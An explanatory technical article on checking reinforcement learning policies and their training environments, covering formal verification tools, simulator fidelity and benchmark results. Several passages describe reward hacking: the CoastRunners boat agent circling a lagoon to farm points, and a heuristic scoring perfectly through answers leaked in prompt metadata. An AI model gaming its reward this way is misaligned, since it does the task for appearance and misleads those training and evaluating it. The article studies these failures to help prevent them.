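# Verifying reinforcement learning policies and their training environments

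## The policy, the environment and why both are checked

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. A program takes actions, receives a number (the reward) that scores what happened, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Engineers train controllers for robots and aircraft this way, and AI companies use the same method to train language models that write code and operate computers. The policy is the learned rule, usually a neural network, that chooses the actions. The environment is everything the policy interacts with during training. To reduce cost and risk, it is normally a simulator or software sandbox that stands in for the place where the policy will later work. Anyone who claims that a policy is safe therefore relies on both the policy and the environment, and either can be faulty.

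OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a case in which the environment was at fault. OpenAI trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people take the aim to be finishing the course quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the score comes from hitting targets along the route. OpenAI used the score as the reward, assuming that a high-scoring agent would also race well. The agent settled in an isolated lagoon and circled widely, repeatedly knocking over the same three targets and timing each pass for when they reappeared. Although it caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way along the track, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

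Circling in the lagoon was an excellent solution to the problem OpenAI had set. Google DeepMind (2020) later described the targets as a shaping reward, which gives reward for intermediate steps to make a task easier to learn, and pointed out that this one had changed the optimal policy. A better learning algorithm would therefore only have learned to circle sooner. Shaping does not change the optimal policy when it is "potential-based", meaning that the reward added at each step is the change in some fixed function of the state. Under such a reward, the boat would lose on one side of a loop whatever it gained on the other, so circling would earn nothing (discounting aside), whereas the CoastRunners targets gave points on every lap. The remedies OpenAI proposed, such as learning from human demonstrations or human feedback, all replace or supplement the score as the training signal.

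### The parts of an environment

The usual mathematical description of such a problem is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, define it by a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities P, a reward function and a discount factor γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. It depends on the current state and action alone; how the agent got there makes no difference. A policy π maps each state to an action, or to a set of probabilities over actions, and training looks for the policy with the highest expected return,

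J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ makes later ones count for less. The policy and the environment running together form a closed loop. Each action changes the state, and so changes the next input to the policy.

The policy often does not receive the full state. A robot has camera images, and a coding agent has the text its last command printed. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a partially observable MDP, which adds a set of observations and a rule that generates them from the hidden state. The policy then maps the whole history of observations, actions and rewards to the next action, which for a language model is text.

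In practice, environments are programs, with parts that the mathematical definition leaves out. Gymnasium, a widely used open-source library, gives environments a common form. In *Gymnasium*, Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024) describe a version of it that divides the code into functions for the initial state, the observation, the transition, the reward and the end of the episode. The last of these has no counterpart in the classical definition. An environment has five parts to check: the dynamics (with the starting states), the observations, the reward or grading code, the rules for ending an episode, and the interface to the training algorithm. An error in any of them can change what the policy learns.

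The rules for ending an episode affect what a policy learns. Gymnasium distinguishes termination, when an episode ends because of the state reached, from truncation, when a time limit runs out. Learning algorithms estimate the reward still to come, and that estimate must be zero after a termination but not after a truncation. Towers and colleagues illustrate the effect with a race over a fixed number of laps. If the finish counts as termination, the best policy may cross the line on a course that would wreck the car a moment later, because nothing after the line affects its reward. If the finish counts as truncation, the policy learns to drive as though the race would go on, so it gives up some reward within the measured laps but finishes more safely.

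The interface can spoil training even when the environment behind it is correct. Training programs commonly run many copies of an environment at once and restart each copy automatically when its episode ends, so the observation returned after the final step belongs to the next episode. *Jaxnasium* (2026), which presents another environment library, stores the true last observation separately for this reason. A trainer that used the returned observation after a truncation would estimate the old episode's future reward from the first observation of the new one.

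The vocabulary is looser in work on language models. Barber and Denain, who gathered the views of 18 people in the industry for the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI in early 2026, use "environment" for the available actions and the surrounding files or applications, and "task" for a prompt together with a grader, which scores the attempt. The older, broader sense of "environment" includes the grader, and it is more useful for checking because the parts interact. For example, *Agent World Model* (2026) describes synthetic environments in which grading depends on the state of a database. An incomplete update to that state, or a timeout, can make the grade wrong even if the grading code is correct.

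### The world, the simulator and the model

In discussions of safety, "the environment" can mean three things, and a result about one does not automatically hold for the others. *An Introductory Tutorial on Verification and Validation of Simulation Models* (Sargent, 2015) distinguishes the real system, the conceptual model (a mathematical or logical description of that system) and the computer program that implements the model. For a warehouse robot, these are the robot on its actual floor, the equations that a proof can reason about, and the physics code in which the policy trained. The code may contain a bug or a numerical shortcut that the equations lack, and the equations may omit some friction that the floor has. A proof about the equations applies to the code or the floor only if someone has separately shown that the equations match it in the respects that matter.

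The gaps vary from case to case. The CoastRunners agent trained in the game it was meant to play, so there was no gap between a simulator and the real environment. For coding agents there is usually no mathematical model, only a sandbox and the real repositories it stands in for.

Engineers distinguish verification from validation. Verification checks whether something meets a stated property. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) describes formal verification as a procedure with three inputs: a model S of the system, a model E of its environment and a property Φ. The output is yes or no, and a "no" typically comes with a counterexample, an execution in which the property fails. Validation checks the inputs, including whether Φ is the property people actually want and whether E describes the place where the system will run. For example, someone could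 have verified that the boat agent outscores human players on average, but Φ would have been the wrong property.

Sargent applies the same two terms to simulators. Verifying a simulator means establishing that the program correctly implements the conceptual model, while validating it means establishing that its results are accurate enough for the intended purpose and conditions of use. A simulator may be accurate enough to compare two ways of walking but not to estimate how often a robot falls. Sargent adds that accuracy under many tested conditions does not guarantee accuracy across the full range of intended conditions.

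Seshia and colleagues put environment modelling first among five challenges for verified AI. A device driver has a well-defined interface with its surroundings, so an analyst can write a permissive model that includes every behaviour the surroundings might show, plus some impossible ones. For a car in rush-hour traffic, it may be impossible even to list the relevant variables, and a model permissive enough to cover every real behaviour produces so many spurious failures that verification becomes useless. The analyst therefore has to narrow the model, and each restriction is an assumption about the environment. Writing down the environment model E makes those assumptions explicit, which is the role *Trustworthy AI* (2020) gives it. The assumptions can still be wrong, and *Sciduction* (2012) notes that "bugs can be missed due to incorrect environment modeling."

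### Two different questions

Checking a policy means holding it fixed and varying the situation to see whether it ever does something forbidden, over all the starting states, disturbances and sensor errors of interest.

Some claims about a policy can be checked without a model of its environment. *Challenges in the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (van Wesel and Goodloe, 2017) uses an automatic gearbox trained by reinforcement learning as its running example. One requirement is that the controller never shifts down in first gear. This is an open-loop property, a claim about single decisions, and once training has stopped an analyst can check it from the policy's mapping of states to actions. Another requirement is that the controller never drives the engine above 6,000 revolutions per minute. This depends on how the car responds to each decision, so it can't be checked from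 the policy alone, because without a model of the car any action might lead to any state. Most of what people mean by safety is closed-loop in this way. Marzari and colleagues note that a policy can be robust at every step and still end in an unsafe state, because small errors accumulate over a long run.

Someone who checks an environment holds it fixed and varies the policy, looking for any policy that collects high reward without doing the job and any manoeuvre that the simulator permits but the real system could never perform. This does not require a trained policy. *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a simple probe of gpu-train-debug, an environment in which a language model diagnoses broken configurations for training jobs. On an early version, a keyword heuristic scored 1.000 because metadata in the prompt revealed the answers.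 After the repair, the same heuristic scored 0.296, while gpt-4.1-mini, a mid-range model, scored 0.676. The leak was in the observations, so even a perfect grader would not have protected against it.

Reward hacking means earning high reward in a way the designer did not intend. According to NIST, the US standards agency, developers must design training tasks carefully to keep models from converging on such solutions. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* defines the problem formally, relative to a set of policies. The same pair of written and intended rewards may be safe over a small set of policies and open to gaming over a larger one. An environment may therefore be sound for every policy a weak learner can reach but exploitable by one that a stronger learner finds, so a clean record with last year's model is weak evidence about how the environment will hold up with this year's.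 The people Barber and Denain consulted consistently named robustness to reward hacking as the most important mark of a good environment, even though models had become less prone to it over the preceding year.

### A cart beside a drop

In the boat race, the reward was wrong but the dynamics were right. The opposite fault is harder to notice. In an invented example, a cart can reach its goal in 10 moves along the edge of a drop or in 14 moves by a route away from it. Each move gives a reward of -1, a fall gives -1,000 and ends the run, and training looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward. The simulator's code gives the cart a 0.0001 chance of slipping and falling on each move along the edge, but on the real floor the chance is 0.01.

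In the simulator, where the policy is trained, the probability of a fall somewhere along the edge is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)¹⁰, or about 0.001. This adds about 1 to the cost of the moves, for a total of about 11. The detour costs 14, so training produces a policy that takes the edge route. A safety engineer then checks the policy against a rule that the probability of a fall must not exceed 0.01. The engineer uses the same simulator, finds a probability of 0.001, a tenth of the limit, and approves the policy. In reality the probability is 1 − (1 − 0.01)¹⁰, or about 0.096.

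| | In the simulator | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of slipping, per edge move | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| Chance of a fall on the edge route | 0.001 | 0.096 |
| Expected cost of the edge route | about 11 | about 105 |
| Expected cost of the detour | 14 | 14 |
| Cheaper route | edge | detour |
| Edge route within the limit of 0.01 | yes | no |

The training algorithm and the engineer both calculated correctly, but from the same wrong number. The algorithm used it to choose the route and the engineer used it to judge that choice, so the check could not catch the error. More simulated runs would only estimate the figure of 0.001 more precisely. A formal proof with 0.0001 in its environment model would be logically valid but just as misleading.

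The simulator's error also explains why the policy chose the edge. The edge has a lower expected cost than the detour only if the chance of slipping is below about 0.0004. The simulator's figure is below that threshold, but the true figure is far above it. Training minimises the cost computed in the simulator, so it can favour a route whose cost is low only because the simulator is wrong. The reverse error would do little harm. If the simulator had overstated the danger of a safe edge, the cart would have taken the detour and incurred about 3 units of unnecessary cost.

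Only information from outside the simulator can expose the problem. In thirty runs of the real cart along the edge, with a net below, the probability of at least one fall would be 0.95; if the simulator were right, it would be 0.03. Tracing where the number came from might also expose the problem. If someone measured 0.01 and mistyped it, verifying the code against the intended model would reveal the typo. If someone correctly measured 0.0001 on a dry floor but the real floor is wet, the code matches its model, and only validation against the real floor will help.

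Marzari and colleagues observe that most published methods for checking policies assume the dynamics are known or accurately approximated, which leaves this problem out. Where no model exists, the trainer can learn one alongside the policy, but van Wesel and Goodloe warn that a proof based on it relies heavily on the training environment being representative of the place of use. The cart's training environment does not meet that condition. According to *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (2026), conclusions from testing in simulation also depend strongly on how well the sampled conditions represent and cover those of actual operation. For language-model agents, Li and colleagues find established ways to evaluate whether an environment is correct, but far less research on its fidelity, meaning how closely it matches what it simulates.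 The main reason to examine the environment separately is that training and checking can share the same error.

Several kinds of evidence can be used to check the policy and the environment. Researchers can prove properties of the policy, the environment model or the two together, and they can search for concrete failures in simulation. They can also introduce faults into an environment deliberately to measure the effect on training, audit environments already in use for such faults, and compare simulated results with real ones in paired trials.

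## Proofs about the policy alone

Open-loop verification checks claims about single decisions, such as the rule that the gearbox controller never shifts down in first gear. The analyst supplies the policy network f, a set X of inputs and a set Y of unsafe outputs, and asks whether f(x) is in Y for any x in X. Any such x is a counterexample, and if there are none, the policy makes no unsafe decision on inputs in X.

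Marzari and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that steers by lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. From the distance readings and the position of the goal, the network scores three actions: forward (y₀), left (y₁) and right (y₂). The robot takes the action with the highest score, and it must not drive forward when an obstacle is directly ahead. Suppose the lidar shows an obstacle 0.50 metres ahead and each reading is accurate to within 0.05 metres. X then contains every combination of readings within 0.05 metres of the ones shown, and Y contains every output in which y₀ is at least as large as both y₁ and y₂. A proof can cover all the combinations in X, which no amount of testing can do. Tools often add a final layer that computes max(y₁, y₂) − y₀, so they only have to check whether one number can be zero or less.

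### Solving for a counterexample

One approach is to write the whole question as a set of constraints and look for a solution. Most of a network consists of weighted sums, which are linear equations that computers solve quickly. The units between the sums are harder to handle. The most common kind, the ReLU, outputs max(0, z) for an input z, so each one adds two cases. The output is 0 if z is negative and z otherwise. A network with 300 ReLUs has 2³⁰⁰ combinations of cases, or about 10⁹⁰. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) identifies this exponential growth as the main obstacle to using general-purpose solvers.

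*Reluplex* (2017) presents a solver that avoids most of these combinations. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear problems, and works in four steps:

1. It finds values that satisfy the linear constraints, ignoring for the moment the rule that ties each ReLU's output to its input.
2. It picks a ReLU whose values disagree, such as an input of 2 with an output of 0, and changes one of them to match.
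3. It restores any linear constraint that the change has broken, and repeats.
4. If these repairs do not settle a ReLU, it splits the problem into that ReLU's two cases and solves each separately.

If all the values come to agree, they describe a counterexample. If every case ends in a contradiction, no counterexample exists. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) notes that many ReLUs never need splitting, which is why the method is practical. *DeepSafe* (2017) describes Reluplex as sound, meaning it never passes an unsafe network, and complete, meaning it always reaches an answer given enough time. Reluplex could handle networks about ten times larger than earlier methods could. Its successors include Marabou, which extends it directly, and NeuralSAT, which uses a technique from logic solvers: it records why a combination of cases failed so that it doesn't try that combination again.

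### Propagating bounds

The other main approach computes a range that is certain to contain every possible output. Take a tiny network, y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(1 − x), with x between 0 and 1. Neither ReLU receives a negative input, so y = x + (1 − x) = 1 for every x. Suppose any output of 1.6 or more is unsafe. The simplest method, interval arithmetic, passes a lower and an upper bound through each operation.

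| Inputs x | ReLU(x) | ReLU(1 − x) | Bounds on y |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 1] | [0, 1] | [0, 1] | [0, 2] |
| [0, 0.5] | [0, 0.5] | [0.5, 1] | [0.5, 1.5] |
| [0.5, 1] | [0.5, 1] | [0, 0.5] | [0.5, 1.5] |

The bounds of [0, 2] on y for the whole input range are correct but too loose to prove that y stays below 1.6. An output of 2 would need x to be 1 in one term and 0 in the other, which interval arithmetic allows because it does not track that both terms use the same x. Splitting the inputs at 0.5 gives an upper bound of 1.5 on each half, which proves that y stays below 1.6.

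The policy is safe on X if the over-approximated set of outputs does not overlap Y. If the two sets overlap, the result is inconclusive, because the network may never produce any of the outputs in the overlap. The tool must then tighten its bounds or find an actual counterexample.

Splitting can require many pieces. In the example, a piece of width w gives bounds of 1 − w and 1 + w, so proving that y stays below 1.1 by repeated halving takes 16 pieces. A network with five inputs, each cut that finely, would need 16⁵ pieces, about a million. Modern tools therefore choose their splits carefully and get tighter bounds by carrying linear functions of the input through the network instead of two numbers. In the example, this gives x + (1 − x) = 1 without splitting. When a ReLU's input could have either sign, they enclose its output between two straight lines. The leading tool, α,β-CROWN, adjusts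 the slopes of such lines to tighten the result, and can split on a ReLU's two cases as well as on the input. With exhaustive splitting, bound propagation can be complete too.

Results from VNN-COMP, an annual competition between verification tools, suggest how much splitting contributes. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report results on ACAS Xu, a set of networks that advise aircraft which way to turn to avoid collisions. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entry that propagates bounds without splitting, proved 54 of the 139 properties that hold. α,β-CROWN, which uses the same underlying library but adds splitting, proved all 139.

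### Why the problem is hard

Open-loop verification is NP-hard, so a method that could verify every network quickly could also quickly solve a huge family of problems for which no fast method is known. One of these is 3-SAT, which asks whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c". A benchmark in VNN-COMP 2026 consists of 3-SAT problems rewritten as ReLU networks, and a simplified version of this rewriting shows why verification and 3-SAT are equally hard.

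Each input stands for one variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The clause "a or b or not c" fails only when a and b are 0 and c is 1, so ReLU(c − a − b) is 1 when the clause fails and 0 when it holds. The network's first output is the sum of these terms over all clauses. Inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, so a second output sums ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5) over every input x. On the range from 0 to 1, this sum is zero only when every input is exactly 0 or 1. An input to the network is unsafe if it makes both outputs zero. Such an input exists exactly when the clauses can all be true together, so a tool that can decide whether the network has an unsafe input can also solve the logic problem.

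This describes the worst case. Many practical networks are much easier to verify, but no tool can guarantee an answer in reasonable time for every policy of a given size.

### Mapping the unsafe inputs

A single counterexample does not show whether the policy fails at one isolated point or across half of X, so some methods look for the whole set of inputs in X whose outputs fall in Y. According to Marzari and colleagues, developers can use this set to collect more training data from the failing region, build a fallback controller that keeps the system out of it, or estimate how serious the remaining risk is. Finding the whole set is harder than finding one counterexample. In the 3-SAT network, it amounts to counting all the satisfying assignments, which is a #P-hard problem and at least as hard as the NP-hard problem of deciding whether one exists.

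*On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2025) compares four methods on VCAS, another aircraft collision avoidance system. Each method describes the region as a collection of simple shapes, mostly boxes. The 2026 survey repeats the paper's figures.

| Method | Time | Share of the region covered | Wrongly included | Shapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
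| Exact enumeration | 6,352 s | 100% | 0% | 131 |
| PREMAP | 12.8 s | 90.8% | 0% | 15 |
| ε-ProVe | 0.65 s | 90.48% | 0.02% | 122 |
| RF-ProVe | 0.3 s | 90.5% | 0.06% | 15 |

The approximate methods covered about 90% of the region in 0.3 to 12.8 seconds, while the exact method took an hour and three quarters. The approximate methods could stop at 90%, a target set in advance. The networks were very small, with a single hidden layer of 21 units, according to *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks (Full Version)* (2023). Although the survey labels the region unsafe, it is the set of inputs for which the network prefers the first of its nine advisories, which may be the right choice. The figures therefore measure how fast the methods map a region, not how often VCAS is wrong.

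The two fastest methods give statistical guarantees instead of proofs. RF-ProVe trains decision trees on sampled inputs to propose boxes, then draws fresh samples from a box and keeps it only if every sample is in the region. If less than 99.5% of a box were in the region, the probability that 1,379 samples would all be in it is below 0.001.

An input outside an approximate map of the unsafe inputs is guaranteed to be safe only if the map is an over-approximation, meaning that it contains every unsafe input. If the map covers only 90% of them, an input outside it may still be unsafe. *PREMAP* (2024) describes a tool that computes both kinds of map. On VCAS, its over-approximation took about one second to compute and was about 4% too large.

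Larger policies are harder for these methods. Exact enumeration could not handle controllers with two hidden layers of 64 units for the standard test tasks Cartpole and Lunarlander. Marzari, Bicego and colleagues report that on Dubins rejoin, an aircraft formation task whose controller has two layers of 256 units, PREMAP reached 78.7% coverage in 656 seconds, short of the 90% target. RF-ProVe reached 90.08% in 66 seconds, with 0.3% wrongly included.

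### What the tools handled in 2026

VNN-COMP 2026 had no benchmark based on those reinforcement learning tasks, but several of its benchmarks involved control. Each benchmark was a set of questions with a time limit, which for ACAS Xu was just under two minutes per question.

| Benchmark | Subject | Parameters | Inputs | Questions answered by the best tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Turn advisories for aircraft | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 (three tools) |
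| LinearizeNN | Steering a taxiing aircraft by camera | 203,000 | 4 | 60 of 60 (nine tools) |
| Cersyve | Safety certificates for control tasks | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | 12 of 12 (three tools) |
| LSNC-ReLU | Stability of a drone controller | 275 | 6 | 80 of 80 (two tools) |

On another benchmark, for adaptive cruise control, α,β-CROWN solved all 50 instances and two other tools each solved 49. The ACAS Xu results are a large advance on the original checks, which took from seconds to days, with some never finishing. The networks tested in Cersyve and LSNC-ReLU include a model of the dynamics, so those results concern more than the policy.

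The number of parameters in a network is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. On LSNC-ReLU, with 275 parameters, no tool outside the top two answered more than 9 of the 80 questions, but α,β-CROWN answered all 18 questions about an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The classifier questions concern changes to the pixels of a given image. When those changes are small, most ReLUs stay in one case throughout X. A control property often covers a wide range of states, so many ReLUs switch between cases.

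The code for a sound method can still have bugs. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 incorrect or unsupported answers from NeuralSAT, 58 from nnenum, another established tool, and one from α,β-CROWN. Vibecheck, which came second overall, had none, although its developers produced it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. These counts may be too low, because the organisers usually do not know the right answer and can mark a claimed proof as wrong only when another tool produces a valid counterexample. Many methods also assume exact real arithmetic, whereas the deployed network computes with rounded numbers, so the two can disagree close to the boundary of Y. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

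### Policies with memory, and transformers

The policies discussed so far respond only to their current input. A recurrent policy also uses a hidden state, a list of numbers that summarises what it has observed and done. The analyst must check whether any hidden state that can arise leads to an unsafe action. The usual bounds include many hidden states that cannot arise, which causes false alarms.

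Marzari and Marchesini (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, measured how quickly computing time grows with the size of the policy and the grid. They adapted an existing method to calculate how often small grid-navigation policies choose an action that leads to a collision. The calculation took 223 seconds for a policy with 4 hidden units on a 4×4 grid and 1,051 seconds for one with 8 units on an 8×8 grid. For one with 12 units on a 16×16 grid, it had not finished after 45 minutes.

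Their own method, RNN-ProVe, trains a classifier to recognise hidden states that can arise, then estimates the violation rate from samples. On the smallest grid, it gave 1.42% in a fraction of a second, compared with 1.44% from the slow method. Sampling without the classifier gave 23.87%, because most of the sampled states could never occur. On the largest grid, the estimate was 0.79% with an error margin of 2.61 percentage points, so the true rate could be zero. The method also assumes that training produced a representative range of histories, so its result depends partly on the training environment.

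Verification tools are further from covering transformers, the networks behind language models. Attention, unlike a ReLU network, is not piecewise linear, and a transformer's input is a history of varying length. The vision transformers in VNN-COMP 2026 have two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters, and α,β-CROWN proved 123 of 200 properties about them. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs of all 200, but the benchmark's designers had removed most cases with known counterexamples, so a faulty tool that always returned "safe" would also have scored 200.

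*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports checks of whether GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, produces the same next token (a word or part of a word) when its internal representation of the input changes very slightly. The method multiplies its error estimates by 2, a factor chosen because it removed every wrong result in 450 trials on GPT-2 and a smaller model. Since the factor rests on trials, the checks are useful evidence but not a proof.

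Even with a much faster tool, it would still be unclear what to prove about a language-model agent. A shell command spans many tokens, and whether it is harmful depends on the files it acts on. Sets of text inputs are also hard to define. SafeNLP, another VNN-COMP benchmark, converts paraphrases of a sentence into points in a 30-dimensional space and draws the smallest box around them. Two tools answered all 1,080 of its questions, but they checked a classifier with only about 4,000 parameters that takes the converted sentences as input. A new paraphrase may fall outside the box, where the proof does not apply.

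### What a single decision leaves out

These proofs leave out the environment's dynamics, so a policy can satisfy every property and still crash. Suppose the lidar robot provably never drives forward when an obstacle is straight ahead. It meets a box, turns slightly left, and now sees the box a little to its right. That reading lies outside X, so the robot may drive forward and hit the box with its right side. An analyst could add a property for the new reading, but deciding which readings should rule out driving forward requires knowing the robot's width, speed and turning circle, which are part of the environment.

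The set X also depends on the environment. The margin of 0.05 metres is an assumption about the sensor's error, and if a glass door shifts a reading by 0.20 metres, the proof no longer covers that reading. The missing dynamics matter in practice. Tools can now prove or disprove every standard property of the ACAS Xu networks within minutes, but analyses that also model the aircraft's motion have found collisions.

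## Proofs about the policy and an environment model together

Closed-loop verification includes the environment's dynamics, which proofs about single decisions leave out. The analyst supplies a policy π and an environment model f, which together give a map g(x) = f(x, π(x)) from each state x to the next. The analyst then checks whether repeated steps of g can lead from any starting state to an unsafe one. Reachability analysis does this by tracking sets of states through time. Probabilistic model checking computes the probability of failure, and certificates can prove safety for all time without following any trajectory. All these methods need equations or transition probabilities for the environment, so they suit vehicles, robots and small games but not most coding agents.

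### Following a set of states

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, use an environment model in which the next state is

x + (F(x) + B·π(x) + ε)·δ.

F(x) is the rate at which the state changes on its own, B converts the policy's action into a further rate of change, ε is a disturbance from a set that the analyst chooses, and δ is the length of a time step. Forward reachability starts from the set of all allowed starting states and works in four steps:

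1. The tool bounds the actions the policy can take anywhere in the current set, using the open-loop methods.
2. It applies the dynamics to every state, action and disturbance within those bounds, and encloses the results in a simple shape such as a box.
3. It checks whether this new set overlaps the unsafe states.
4. It repeats the process from the new set, up to a fixed number of steps.

If no set overlaps the unsafe states, the closed loop is safe for that many steps. When the task also has a goal, one of the sets must lie entirely inside the goal region. As with single decisions, an overlap with the unsafe states is inconclusive. The guarantee holds only for disturbances in the chosen set and assumes that F and B are correct.

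### Why the sets grow

The enclosing sets can quickly become useless, as an invented example shows. A drone should hover at a fixed height, and each second its policy corrects half of the remaining error. If the error is x metres, the action is −0.5x and the next error is x − 0.5x = 0.5x. The drone starts within 1 metre of the right height and must stay within 2 metres of it. Interval arithmetic treats the error and the action as unrelated, so it allows for a drone 1 metre too high receiving the command meant for one 1 metre too low.

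| Time | Largest true error | Largest computed error |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 m | 1 m |
| 1 s | 0.5 m | 1.5 m |
| 2 s | 0.25 m | 2.25 m |
| 3 s | 0.13 m | 3.4 m |
| 5 s | 0.03 m | 7.6 m |

After two seconds the computed set crosses the 2-metre limit and the proof fails, although the drone itself stays within the limit. The ratio between the two columns triples every second because each step starts from a set that already includes the excess from the previous step. Carrying x as a linear function through both the policy and the dynamics gives 0.5x and removes the excess here. But most real dynamics contain sines and products, which a tool can only enclose between linear bounds, so some excess enters at every step.

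The enclosing shape adds its own error, known as the wrapping effect. The smallest upright box around a square turned by 45 degrees is about 1.41 times as wide as the square. Eight such turns bring the square back to its original position, but a tool that draws a new box after each turn, and then turns that box, ends with a box 16 times as wide as the original square.

Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, measured this growth for a rover that a neural network steers towards a goal behind an obstacle. They computed the set of states from which the rover might hit the obstacle within a given time, once with NNV 2.0, an established tool that propagates sets, and once with their own method. NNV's set was 1.86 times as large as theirs for 0.5 seconds and 3.17 times as large for 2.5 seconds. Their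 set is also a cautious estimate, so NNV's true excess is probably larger.

Their method, Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, avoids the boxes. For each point on a grid of states, it calculates how close the rover would come to the obstacle if every error were the worst possible. The drawback is the size of the grid. With 100 points along each of the rover's three dimensions, the grid has a million points. A drone with 12 state variables would need 10²⁴ points at the same resolution.

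Lin and colleagues also verified an aircraft that taxis along a runway at 5 metres per second, with a neural network estimating its position from camera images. The proof needs a limit on the network's errors, which they took from a set of test images. They could prove that the aircraft stays on the runway for 20 seconds when the limit covered 99.68% of the errors in the test set. When it covered 99.7%, the aircraft could leave the runway. The proof leaves out the rarest errors, which may matter most. The test images also came from a flight simulator, so whether the limit holds on a real runway depends on how well the simulator imitates one.

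### What the tools can prove

The ARCH-COMP competition compares tools for closed-loop verification each year, much as VNN-COMP does for single decisions. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes how four tools handled 12 benchmarks. Most of the policies were trained to imitate another controller, but those for spacecraft docking and robot navigation were trained with reinforcement learning. The table shows how long three of the tools took to prove some of the properties.

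| Task | State variables | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
| Quadrotor climbing to a set height | 12 | 33 s | 3,466 s | not proved |
| Navigation, standard training | 4 | 412 s | 135 s | not proved |
| Navigation, robust training | 4 | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | not proved | no result | not proved |

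These networks are small, with at most 1,000 neurons and five hidden layers. The range of starting states matters as much as the network. CROWN-Reach verified the quadrotor only after dividing its starting states into 1,024 subsets, and JuliaReach succeeded only when each starting range was narrowed to a hundredth of its original width.

The two navigation policies do the same job and were both trained with reinforcement learning. The second was trained on sets of nearby states instead of single points, so CORA could verify it about 180 times faster. A developer who plans to prove something about a policy can therefore make the proof much easier by choosing how to train it.

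In the docking task, the spacecraft must keep below a speed limit that falls as it approaches its target. Simulated runs look stable, but the set of reachable states that CORA computes grows uncontrollably over the 40 seconds. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to the nonlinear speed limit. The starting states also leave little room for overestimation, because at the nearest permitted corner the spacecraft may already be moving at 0.396 metres per second under a limit of 0.403. JuliaReach proved the property once the starting velocities were halved.

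The same policy can meet a safety requirement in one environment model and violate it in another that treats time differently. One benchmark requires a pendulum's angle to stay between 0 and 1 radian throughout the second half of a one-second run. In the competition's standard model, the pendulum moves continuously, while the policy reads its state every 0.05 seconds and holds each action until the next reading. Three tools proved that the policy meets the requirement under this model. The fourth, immrax, modeled the same policy as updating its action continuously and found a run that violates the requirement. Akinwande and colleagues, who used the same network but modeled the pendulum's motion in discrete steps, also found that the requirement fails.

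In September 2026, Akinwande and colleagues presented CLIPPER, a tool that links a copy of the policy and the dynamics for every time step into one graph. By default, it encloses the states in a box after each step. If a check fails with these boxes, it carries linear bounds through the graph from the first state, which preserves the connections between steps that boxes discard. If the bounds are still too loose, it can split a neuron's range, as open-loop tools do, or the range of a state variable at any step.

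They tested CLIPPER on discrete-time versions of 12 instances from the 2025 competition. The specification holds for eight of these, and CLIPPER certified six. It computed the reachable sets for the other four, for a total of 10 instances solved. CORA solved eight, immrax seven and three other tools four each. None of the tools solved the quadrotor or the docking task in discrete time; the quadrotor proofs in the table are for continuous time.

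CLIPPER was faster than the two older tools most like it on every instance they support. On a unicycle model of a car, it took 79 seconds, while the older tools took 3,941 and 16,348. CORA took only 13 seconds. CLIPPER was probably slower than CORA because the car's turns rotate the set of states, and CLIPPER's boxes fit a rotated set badly.

### Searching backwards from a collision

*Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) examines whether the ACAS Xu networks prevent collisions when the model includes the aircraft's motion.

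The policy's designers modeled encounters between two aircraft as an MDP and solved it by dynamic programming, which calculates the best action in each state directly from the model, rather than by reinforcement learning. This produced a very large lookup table, which researchers compressed by a factor of 1,000 into 45 neural networks. Each network covers one combination of the previous advisory (five options) and the time left until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values). Once a second, the network in use advises either no turn or a weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second) turn to the left or right.

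Bak and Tran made assumptions that favour the system. Each aircraft keeps a constant speed, and the intruder flies straight. The sensors are perfect, and the protected aircraft follows each advisory immediately and exactly. They counted a collision when the aircraft had no vertical separation and were less than 500 feet apart horizontally at one of the once-a-second checks. Every encounter starts with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart, outside the system's range.

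Forward reachability would have to start from a vast number of possible encounters. Bak and Tran started from the collisions instead:

1. They divided all collision states into cells by position, heading, the two speeds, the previous advisory and whether the aircraft were also converging vertically. The coarsest division has 1,267,200 cells.
2. For each cell, they calculated exactly which states one second earlier lead into it under the given advisory. The motion is linear while the advisory stays fixed, so it can run backwards without any approximation.
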